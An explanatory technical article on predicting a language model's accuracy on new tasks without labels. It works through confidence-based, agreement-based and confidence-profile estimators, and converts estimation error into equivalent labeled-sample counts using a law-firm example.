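# Predicting a language model's accuracy on new tasks and prompts without labels

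## The problem: accuracy on a task with no answer key

A language model's accuracy on a task is the share of the task's questions that it answers correctly. Measuring it requires labels, which are either the correct answers or someone's judgment of whether each of the model's answers is correct. Many of the tasks people now use language models for have no labels. Label-free accuracy estimation is the attempt to predict accuracy without them, from signals that are easier to get. These include the probabilities the model computes as it writes, how consistent its answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly, the confidence it states, its agreement with other models, and its scores on other tasks.

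Suppose a law firm has 1,000 research questions that its lawyers have collected over the years. It has chosen one model and written one prompt, and wants to know what share of the answers will be right before anyone relies on them. Published results are not enough to determine that share. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions of U.S. law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% fully correct. The average rate across the models ranged from 14.9% in family law to 44.2% in health law.

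The firm could measure the model's accuracy by labeling all 1,000 questions, but that would be expensive. The attorneys behind that benchmark spent about four hours on each question, including the time to write it. A firm that already has its questions would need less time, but even two hours per question would add up to 2,000 hours, or $1 million at $500 an hour. That rate was the low end for large U.S. firms when Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated in *CUAD* that their collection of expert-annotated contracts was worth over $2 million.

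### The estimation problem

The first large study of the problem, which judged its estimates against labeled samples of various sizes, also gave it a formal statement. In Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, an estimator receives four things:

- a language model M;
- a prompt c, including any worked examples it contains;
- the target task, a set of m questions without labels;
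- a number of calibration tasks, which are other sets of questions that do have labels, typically at least 100 each.

The estimator returns a predicted accuracy Â. The true accuracy is A = (1/m) Σ zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to question i is correct and 0 otherwise. The error of the estimate is |Â − A|. For the firm, m is 1,000. The calibration tasks might be public legal benchmarks or old matters in which partners have already checked the model's answers. The estimator may use every label from those tasks but none from the target task.

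### Probabilities, confidence and error

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing A's 0.48 by the options' total of 0.80 gives 0.60, which can serve as the model's confidence in A. Confidence is harder to measure this way for longer answers. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, and a sentence can be true even if its exact wording is improbable.

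In ordinary use, the software draws each token at random according to these probabilities. This sampling is why one model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. Temperature can also change accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions. With ordinary sampling, the expected score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the expected score rises to three quarters. The firm therefore has to fix its sampling settings, along with the model and the prompt, before its question has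 a definite answer.

A confidence is a number that estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct. Confidences are calibrated when a fraction c of the answers with confidence c are correct. If the model assigns 0.9 to its answers to 500 of the firm's questions and 0.6 to its answers to the other 500, calibration requires 450 correct answers in the first group and 300 in the second. The accuracy is then 0.75, which equals the average confidence.

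AUROC measures how well confidences rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidences give about 0.5. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

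Mean absolute error (MAE) applies to whole tasks. If an estimator predicts accuracies of 80%, 60% and 45% on three tasks and the model scores 74%, 63% and 54%, the predictions are off by 6, 3 and 9 points, and the MAE is 6 points, or 0.06.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* that most research on uncertainty in language models has dealt with single answers. This research tries to estimate the probability that answer y to question x is correct, which *Trust in One Round* (2026) defines as conditional on x, y and the model's internal states. A good method tells the firm which answers to send to a lawyer, but it may not tell the firm how many of the 1,000 are right. Suppose the true accuracy is 70%, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. The AUROC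 is a perfect 1, but the average confidence is about 0.98, which overstates accuracy by 28 points. A constant confidence of 0.7 has an AUROC of 0.5 and can't be used to sort answers, but its average equals the true accuracy.

The two measures can also be only weakly related in practice. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) averaged per-answer predictions of correctness over whole benchmarks. AUROC accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in task-level error in the configurations they examined. They attribute this to the per-answer predictions being noisy but roughly calibrated, so the noise cancels in the average.

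### What changes from image classifiers to language models

Some of the estimators come from work on image classifiers, where the problem is simpler. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) used a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made 3,000 image sets with known labels by taking labeled test images, replacing the backgrounds, rotating and shifting the digits, and altering the colors. The classifier was less accurate on sets farther from the training data (a rank correlation of about −0.91), and they fitted a line to this relation to predict accuracy on new sets. The prediction was 26.3% for one set, where the true accuracy was 25.5%, and 50.1% for another, where it was 64.1%.

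The firm cannot copy this procedure. It has no known training set to measure distance from, because the training text of a large language model is vast and usually undisclosed. It also cannot create labeled variants as easily. Tilting an image of a 7 doesn't change its label, but a small change to the facts of a legal question may change the answer.

A digit classifier must also pick one of ten classes, and nobody disputes which one is right. Free-form answers need grading, and the grading rule can change the score more than the choice of model does. In *Legal Research Bench*, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on its list, 9.4 on average, and every authority it cites checks out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 42.9% by that rule, and the same answers score 85.4% with partial credit. The attorneys in the study agreed with one another on only 83.4% of individual criteria. A language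 model used as a grader did about as well, but it worked from criteria that attorneys had written. The firm has no such criteria, and a model that grades without a key is itself an estimator, so someone has to measure its errors too.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning. The widest accuracy gap they found was 76 points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples shifted accuracy by 30 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared twelve prompt templates on seven models and traced much of the variation to rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong when its wording is unexpected. Recent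 models are still sensitive to the prompt, though less so in the case that *Brittlebench* (2026) highlights, where typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams, by roughly 2%. An accuracy estimate therefore applies only to the prompt it was made for, and the firm can't rely on it once somebody rewrites that prompt.

Finally, "shift" covers more for language models than for image classifiers. In Deng and Zheng's experiments, the classes stay the same and the pictures change. A language model may be given a new task, such as drafting clauses instead of answering questions, or users may start asking about different subjects within the same task. In either case, familiarity with a subject is a weak guide to accuracy. Ren and colleagues had models predict different columns of the same data tables. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in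 performance was between tables, and the other 81% was between tasks on the same table. Part of that 81% arises because some columns are harder for any method to predict. When the researchers compared the model with a conventional one trained on labels, the share between tables rose to 53%.

### Two baselines

An estimator is useful only if it beats what the firm could do without it. The simplest alternative is to predict the model's average accuracy on past tasks, which works better the less its accuracy varies between tasks. Across four models and three collections of tasks, Fu and colleagues found that this prediction had errors of 3.5 to 18 points. The smallest error was on MMLU, for a model that scored 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little variation to predict. A pilot study for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used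 a more varied set of benchmarks. Predicting the average gave an error of 21.7 points, and seven doctoral students who read descriptions of the benchmarks did only slightly better, at 19.6. An estimator with an MAE of 5 points would therefore be much more accurate than the average on some collections of tasks and less accurate on others.

For a law firm, one weakness of the average is that many past scores come from multiple-choice tests. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models on 1,042 questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% on the multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers. The models ranked almost identically on the two formats, with a correlation of 0.94. Old multiple-choice scores could therefore help the firm choose a model but still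 badly mislead it about how often that model is right.

The stronger baseline is a small labeled sample. The firm picks, say, 50 of its questions at random, has lawyers grade the model's answers, and uses the share that are correct as its estimate of accuracy. The estimate has no systematic error on any task, and its random error shrinks predictably as the sample grows.

### How many labels is an estimate worth?

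That predictability makes it possible to express the quality of any label-free estimate as a number of labels. Let p be the model's true accuracy and n the number of questions the firm labels. The sample's accuracy p̂ then has a standard deviation, which Miller gives as the standard error of an evaluation with right-or-wrong scores, of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For moderate n the error p̂ − p roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and the average absolute value of such a quantity is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected absolute error of the sample is therefore

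E|p̂ − p| ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

Setting this equal to an estimator's MAE and solving for n gives the number of labels that would do equally well:

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)/(π × MAE²).

At p = 0.7, a prediction with an MAE of 0.09 is about as accurate as an estimate from 17 labels, and one with an MAE of 0.03 is about as accurate as an estimate from 149. The number of labels is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so cutting the error to a third multiplies the number by nine. If each label takes two hours at $500 an hour, the firm would save about $17,000 with an MAE of 0.09 and $149,000 with an MAE of 0.03.

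| MAE | Labels at p = 0.5 | Labels at p = 0.7 | Labels at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.03 | 177 | 149 | 64 |
| 0.02 | 398 | 334 | 143 |

The square-root formula is a good approximation when p is in the middle of the range. De Moivre found an exact expression for the average error, and Diaconis and Zabell (1991) review its history in *Closed Form Summation for Classical Distributions*. With ten labels and p = 0.7, the exact error is 11.2 points and the formula gives 11.6. *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications* (2013) shows in general that the formula becomes inaccurate when p is near 0 or 1. With ten labels and p = 0.99, for example, the exact error is 1.8 points and the formula gives 2.5.

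Fu and colleagues' measurements allow a check of the formula on real data. For a model with about 27% accuracy, estimating accuracy from 32 labels gave an average error of 5.6 points, where the formula gives 6.2. For a model with about 34% accuracy, 128 labels gave an average error of 2.8 points, where the formula gives 3.3. The measured errors were probably smaller in part because the samples came from finite test sets, some with only about 100 questions, and a sample that includes much of the test set leaves less room for error. Using the formula to convert the measured errors back into label counts gives about 40 labels instead of 32 and 187 instead of 128, so the conversion errs in the estimator's favor.

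A labeled sample is safer than an estimator with the same average error. The sample's error depends only on n and p, whereas the estimator's MAE was measured on tasks for which researchers had labels, and the firm's questions may be unlike any of them. A sample also comes with an error bar, although the textbook version is too narrow for small samples. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that textbook 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When every answer in the sample is correct, the textbook interval has zero width. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which still have some width in that case.

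The conversion also assumes that the labeled questions are independent. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The firm would likewise learn less from ten questions about a single dispute than from ten about separate disputes. However, it could match a given estimator with fewer labels than the table shows by choosing carefully which questions to label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this choice with a secondary model that needed little compute, and estimated performance more accurately from less data than standard practice allows.

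## Theory: what confidence and agreement can say about accuracy

### Average confidence

Let cᵢ be the confidence of the model's answer to question i and, as before, let zᵢ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the firm uses the average confidence as its estimate, the error is

Â − A = (1/m) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ).

Average confidence equals accuracy whenever the gaps between confidence and correctness cancel over the whole task. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) notes that calibration is enough to ensure this. Calibration isn't necessary, though. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 400 are correct, and another 500 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 350 are correct. The model is overconfident by 10 points on the first group and underconfident by 10 points on the second, so its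 average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75.

The confidences don't have to separate right answers from wrong ones either. In the earlier example, a constant 0.7 was enough, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that such a constant is perfectly calibrated. But the constant must equal the accuracy on the target task, which is unknown. Suppose a model is right on 50% of family-law questions and 90% of health-law questions, and the calibration tasks contain equal numbers of both. A constant 0.7 is calibrated on those tasks but 20 points too high for a firm that handles only family law. Confidences of 0.5 for family law and 0.9 for health law would give the right average for any mix of the two. To be useful, confidence therefore has to change with the difficulty of the questions, but it doesn't have to rank the answers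 within one field.

In practice, the gaps often do not cancel. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared eight models' stated confidence with their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with images. All eight were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1 points and the worst model by 59.6.

If the overconfidence were always the same size, the firm could subtract it. A method called difference of confidences does this by starting from the accuracy on the calibration tasks and adding the change in average confidence:

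Â = A_cal + (c̄_target − c̄_cal).

If the model scored 70% on old questions with an average confidence of 0.90, it was overconfident by 20 points. If its average confidence on the new questions is 0.85, subtracting those 20 points gives an estimated accuracy of 65%. However, the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction fitted on easy tasks will therefore tend to give estimates that are too high on hard ones.

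### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses the confidences only to sort answers. It has two steps:

1. On the calibration tasks, find a threshold t such that the share of answers with confidence above t equals the accuracy.
2. On the target task, use the share of answers with confidence above t as the estimate.

Suppose the calibration data consist of ten answers, six of them correct:

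| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The average confidence is 0.87, far above the accuracy of 0.6. Six answers have confidences above a threshold of 0.90, which matches the accuracy. If 450 of the firm's 1,000 answers have confidences above 0.90, the ATC estimate is 45%.

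Memoli Buffa and Del Corro observe that ATC is itself an average of per-answer predictions, each of them either 0 or 1. The error formula for average confidence therefore applies to it. A wrong answer above the threshold adds one to the sum of gaps, and a correct answer below it subtracts one, so

Â − A = (share wrong and above t) − (share correct and below t).

In the ten-answer example, the wrong answer at 0.96 offsets the correct one at 0.84. For the estimate to be right on the target task, wrong answers above the threshold must again be as common as correct answers below it, though both may be more or less common than before. If 120 of the firm's 450 answers above the threshold are wron​g and only 40 of the 550 below it are correct, the true accuracy is 37% and the estimate of 45% is 8 points too high.

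Consistent overconfidence does not change ATC's estimate, because replacing every confidence by a fixed increasing function of itself only moves the threshold. The confidences must vary, though, because if they are all equal, every answer falls on the same side of any threshold. If they vary but are unrelated to correctness, and their distribution is the same on every task, ATC's estimate for every task is the accuracy on the calibration tasks.

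Garg and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier to show which shifts ATC can handle. The classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right class and another that sometimes indicates the wrong one. It makes errors only on examples where the second feature is wrong, and ATC sets its threshold so that the share of those examples with confidence below it equals their error rate. If such examples become more common, the overall error rate and the share of all examples below the threshold rise together, and the estimate stays correct. If the values of the reliable feature move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy. For the firm, the estimate stays correct under a new mix of familiar kinds of question if, within each kind, wrong answers above the threshold are as common as right answers below it. The estimate may be wrong if questions of a familiar kind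 become harder.

Their experiments with real classifiers show a similar divide. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the test sets included newly collected photographs and sketches. ATC's MAE on these was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence after calibration on the original data. When the test images showed subtypes of objects absent from training, ATC's MAE ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. For text, they used a small language model fine-tuned to choose among fixed classes. ATC's MAE was 1.6 points when the model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews and 7.1 when it detected toxic comments.

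### Agreement between repeated answers

The firm can also estimate accuracy without confidences. It asks the model each question twice, with ordinary sampling, and counts how often the two answers match. Under one condition, the expected share of matches equals the model's expected accuracy.

Let qₖ(x) be the probability that the model gives answer k to question x, counting different wordings of the same answer as one answer. Two independently sampled answers to x are both k with probability qₖ(x)², so they agree with probability Σₖ qₖ(x)².

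The condition is that q is calibrated over all possible answers. Take every pair of a question and a possible answer to which the model gives probability v, and let N be the number of such pairs. Calibration means that the answer is correct in vN of them. One draw produces the answer in any given pair with probability v, so these pairs contribute v × vN = v²N correct answers on average. Two draws both produce that answer with probability v², so the pairs also contribute v²N matches. Adding up over all values of v and dividing by the number of questions gives

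accuracy of one draw = agreement of two draws = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ qₖ(xᵢ)².

Suppose a model assigns probabilities q = (0.8, 0.2) to the two possible answers to each of ten questions. If the model is calibrated, the likelier answer is correct on eight questions and the other on two. Averaged over the ten questions, a sampled answer is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and two sampled answers to the same question agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The two probabilities are equal only on average, since the chance of being right on any single question is either 0.8 or 0.2. The equality also applies only to sampled answers. If the firm always used the likelier answer, its accuracy would be 80%, and it should estimate this by averaging the highest probability for each question instead of using the agreement rate.

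The result comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds, and found that the two classifiers disagreed on unlabeled images about as often as each was wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of images and had an average error rate of 33.7%. Their theorem treats the trained networks as draws from a calibrated distribution. The source of the randomness doesn't matter, so the theorem also covers two answers sampled from one language model.

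The theorem requires calibration on the target task, and for every possible answer, not just the most likely one. It equates average disagreement with average error over all possible draws, so a single pair of runs will deviate somewhat. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the total calibration error over all answers. That bound can be loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0 points.

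Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof and called the method circular, because checking calibration on the target task requires labels from that task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, calibration worsened as networks disagreed more, and worsened further under distribution shift. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the theorem doesn't explain. In their example of miscalibration, a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but the first is correct 70% of the time. Two draws agree 68% of the time, while one draw is right with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%.

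For language models, Matta and colleagues use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the corresponding premise that the frequencies of a model's sampled answers match its degrees of belief in them. Even if that premise holds, the beliefs may be miscalibrated. Temperature changes the frequencies without changing what the model has learned, and at temperature zero two answers should always match, whatever the accuracy. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers from a Qwen reasoning model to each of 1,500 short factual questions and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. The root-mean-square gap between this confidence and accuracy, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 25 points. That was much smaller than the 78-point gap for the model's stated confidence, but still too large to assume calibration.

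Measuring agreement takes little compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that one extra answer per question gives an unbiased but noisy observation of self-consistency, and that pooling over questions removes much of the noise. If the true agreement rate is 68%, comparing two answers to each of 1,000 independent questions estimates it with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

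### Agreement between models with independent errors

Agreement between two different models leads to another formula, under another assumption. Suppose both models have accuracy p on questions with K options, their errors are independent, and each wrong option is equally likely. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they pick the same wrong option with probability 1/(K − 1). The agreement rate is therefore

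a = p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a more general version, which allows the two accuracies to differ, as the baseline for how often independent models would agree. With p = 0.7 and K = 4, it gives 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The firm would run the formula in reverse, by solving for p:

p = [1 + √((K − 1)(Ka − 1))]/K.

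An agreement of 52% on four-option questions then implies an accuracy of 70%. This solution assumes that the models do better than guessing, because with two options, for example, accuracies of 70% and 30% both produce an agreement of 58%.

Under the calibration argument, the same agreement of 0.52 implies an accuracy of 52%, 18 points lower. The formulas differ because independent errors imply that the correct answer has a probability of 0.7 on every question and each wrong answer has 0.1. This distribution is badly underconfident, since its most likely answer is always correct. If a single model's repeated answers behaved this way, taking the most common of many answers would bring its accuracy close to 100%. The independence formula is therefore a poor choice for repeated answers from one model.

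With several models, the accuracies need not be equal. On yes/no questions, if each model is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, independence implies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

for each pair of models i and j. Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, for example, imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% if all three models beat guessing. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) proves that, when errors are independent, the accuracies of several classifiers can be estimated as precisely as desired from enough unlabeled examples. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.

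Shared errors undermine all of these calculations. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 30%. Two of its answers to the same question always agree, so both formulas give an accuracy of 100% instead of 70%. Two models that share these errors would produce the same result. Different models do share errors. On a small set of graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option in 10 of the 15 cases where both were wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

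### Two answer keys

Combining every signal the firm can collect would not solve these problems. Suppose it has the model's answers to all 1,000 questions, every token probability, a hundred repeated answers per question and the answers of ten other models. One possible answer key matches the model's answers on 900 questions, and another matches them on 500. The firm's data would be the same whichever key is right, so any estimator would return the same accuracy in both cases. That estimate would be off by at least 20 percentage points for one of the keys.

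Both answer keys can be realistic. If a court overturns a rule after the model's training ends, the correct answers to many questions change, while the model's answers and probabilities stay the same.

Labels from other tasks do not by themselves remove the ambiguity. Garg and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of the calibration data and the unlabeled target data determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible relationship between the target's inputs and labels. If two relationships remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

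Two reasonable assumptions can also fit the unlabeled data equally well but imply different accuracies. Suppose half of the contract clauses in the firm's old matters are enforceable, and long contracts contain 80% of the enforceable clauses and 20% of the unenforceable ones. Half of the old clauses then come from long contracts. In the new matters, 68% do. A model that always answers "enforceable" was right on 50% of the old clauses. If a clause in a long contract is still enforceable 80% of the time, and one in a short contract 20% of the time, the model is right on 60.8% of the new clauses. If long contracts still contain 80% of the enforceable clauses and 20% of the unenforceable ones, then 80% of the new clauses must be enforceable, and the model is right on 80%.

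Even without such assumptions, disagreement sets an upper limit on the models' average accuracy. If each question has only one correct answer and two models disagree on 400 of 1,000 questions, at least 400 of their 2,000 answers are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 80%. Agreement does not set a lower limit, because complete agreement between two experts does not rule out any possible evaluation of them, as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes. The paper uses disagreement to build alarms that detect when at least one model in a group of graders must have fallen below a chosen accuracy.

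Every estimate of a specific accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about errors, which varies with the signal:

| Signal | What must be true on the target task |
|---|---|
| Average token-based or stated confidence | Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel |
| Difference of confidences | Average overconfidence is the same as on the calibration tasks |
| ATC | Wrong answers above the threshold are as common as correct ones below it |
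| Agreement between repeated answers | The model's answer probabilities are calibrated over all possible answers |
| Agreement between models, by the formula above | Errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line from the original to the shifted data, after a probit transform |
| Scores on other tasks | The pattern that linked scores on past tasks extends to the new one |

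The firm can test any of these assumptions by labeling some of its own questions, but those labels would also measure accuracy directly. Confidence can still reduce the number of labels needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* proposes using confidence only to divide answers into groups, then labeling a random sample from each group and combining the results. Suppose half of the firm's answers are in a high-confidence group that is 95% correct and half are in a low-confidence group that is 45% correct. The overall accuracy is 70%, and the average variance within the groups is 0.1475, compared with 0.21 for all answers together. About 70 labels, split evenly between the groups, would then give the same precision as 100 labels drawn at random. The reduction depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the confidences don't need to be calibrated.

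## Held-out-dataset experiments: token probabilities on short answers

Researchers can test a label-free estimator on datasets that do have labels. They hide one dataset's labels, fit the estimator to the model's scores and accuracies on the other datasets, and predict the model's accuracy on the hidden one. They then compare the prediction with the actual accuracy. They repeat this for each dataset and average the absolute errors to get the mean absolute error (MAE).

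Most of these experiments use short answers, such as a multiple-choice option or a few words. Grading them takes little judgment, and the model's token probabilities are fairly easy to turn into a score.

### Scores for choices and phrases

For multiple-choice questions, the usual score is the normalized probability of the chosen option, which was 0.60 in the earlier example. The other three options had 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Other scores use more of the distribution:

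- The margin is the gap between the two most likely options, here 0.35.
- The entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Here it is 1.03 with natural logarithms, out of a possible 1.39.
- The sum of squares, Σ pₖ², is 0.435 here. It is also the chance that two answers sampled from these probabilities would match.

These scores can rank questions differently. If the probabilities were 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, the confidence would still be 0.60. The margin would fall to 0.22, which suggests more doubt, but the entropy would fall to 0.77, which suggests less.

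A written answer has no fixed list of alternatives over which to normalize its probability. The simplest score is the log-likelihood of the whole answer, Σ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of token t. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the length-normalized version, whose exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Length distorts both the probability of an answer and the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, a model asked for a limitation period might write "Six years", with probabilities of 0.4 for "Six" and 0.99 for "years". The answer's probability is then 0.40 and the geometric mean is 0.63. If the model instead writes a seven-token sentence in which "six" has a probability of 0.4 and every other token has 0.99, the probability is 0.38 but the geometric mean is 0.87. The extra words raise the geometric mean without making the answer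 more likely to be correct. If those six other tokens each had a probability of 0.8 because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, the answer's probability would drop to 0.10, even though the probability of "six" would still be 0.4.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) notes that length normalization removes only some of the bias from length and can overcorrect. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that token probabilities rise steadily toward the end of a response, so longer responses have higher averages. Normalization may hardly matter for very short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested its uncertainty measure with and without normalizing the probabilities on short questions about images, and the AUROCs differed by 0.01 or less. It recommends unnormalized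 probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers.

Normalization doesn't correct for answers that have several valid wordings. A model might give "six years" a probability of 0.5, "6 years" 0.3 and "a six-year period" 0.15. Together, these wordings give the same fact a probability of 0.95, but the answer the model writes has a probability of only 0.5. "Six years" would get the same score if the model split its probability evenly between "six years" and "four years".

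The choice of which tokens to average over also matters. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model write its answers in a fixed format that included a short answer and a more detailed one. The average log-probability of the short answer had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the average over the entire output.

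### Confidence profiles

A log-likelihood is not a number between 0 and 1, so its average can't serve as an estimate of accuracy. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by learning the relation between scores and accuracy from the calibration tasks. Their method has three steps:

1. Score the model's answer to every question in a dataset, using normalized probability for multiple choice and summed log-likelihood for written answers.
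2. Sort the scores and record their values at evenly spaced percentiles. This list is the dataset's confidence profile.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts a dataset's accuracy from its profile.

A profile contains more information than an average. The average confidence is 0.7 whether every answer has a confidence of 0.7 or half have 0.95 and half have 0.45, but the profiles are different.

For the third step, they tried three methods. Nearest neighbors predicts a dataset's accuracy from the accuracies of the datasets with the most similar profiles. The other two were a small neural network and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used 91 datasets in three collections: the subjects of MMLU, other multiple-choice tests, and "closed-book" questions that the model answers in a few words from memory. For the closed-book questions, they predicted F1,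 which gives partial credit for overlapping words, instead of strict accuracy. They tested four models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters on each collection, for a total of 12 settings. They divided each collection into five parts and held out one part at a time. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Model and collection | Boosted trees | Average past accuracy | Mean confidence | ATC |
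|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, other multiple choice | 2.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 37.6 |
| OPT-6.7B, closed-book | 8.1 | 8.4 | n/a | 32.2 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 24.7 |
| OPT-13B, other multiple choice | 2.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 29.4 |
| OPT-13B, closed-book | 6.0 | 18.0 | n/a | 30.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, other multiple choice | 5.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 34.7 |
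| LLaMA-7B, closed-book | 7.0 | 11.6 | n/a | 31.8 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 5.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, other multiple choice | 11.5 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, closed-book | 9.0 | 13.1 | n/a | 31.8 |

Boosted trees beat every baseline in 8 of the 12 settings, but one of those wins is doubtful. Average past accuracy reportedly missed OPT-13B's closed-book scores by an average of 18.0 points, yet the standard deviation of those scores was only 6.3 points, and the average distance from a mean cannot exceed the standard deviation. Using the mean of the other datasets instead adds some error, but hardly enough to triple it. Without that setting, boosted trees had an average error of 5.9 points, compared with 9.1 for average past accuracy.

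Fu and colleagues calculate that the best profile method in each setting estimated accuracy, on average, about as well as testing on 40 labeled examples per task. More than half of the total across settings comes from the two OPT models on the other multiple-choice tests, at 128 labels each. The median setting was equivalent to 32 labels, which would cost the firm $32,000, and two of the LLaMA-13B settings were equivalent to only 8.

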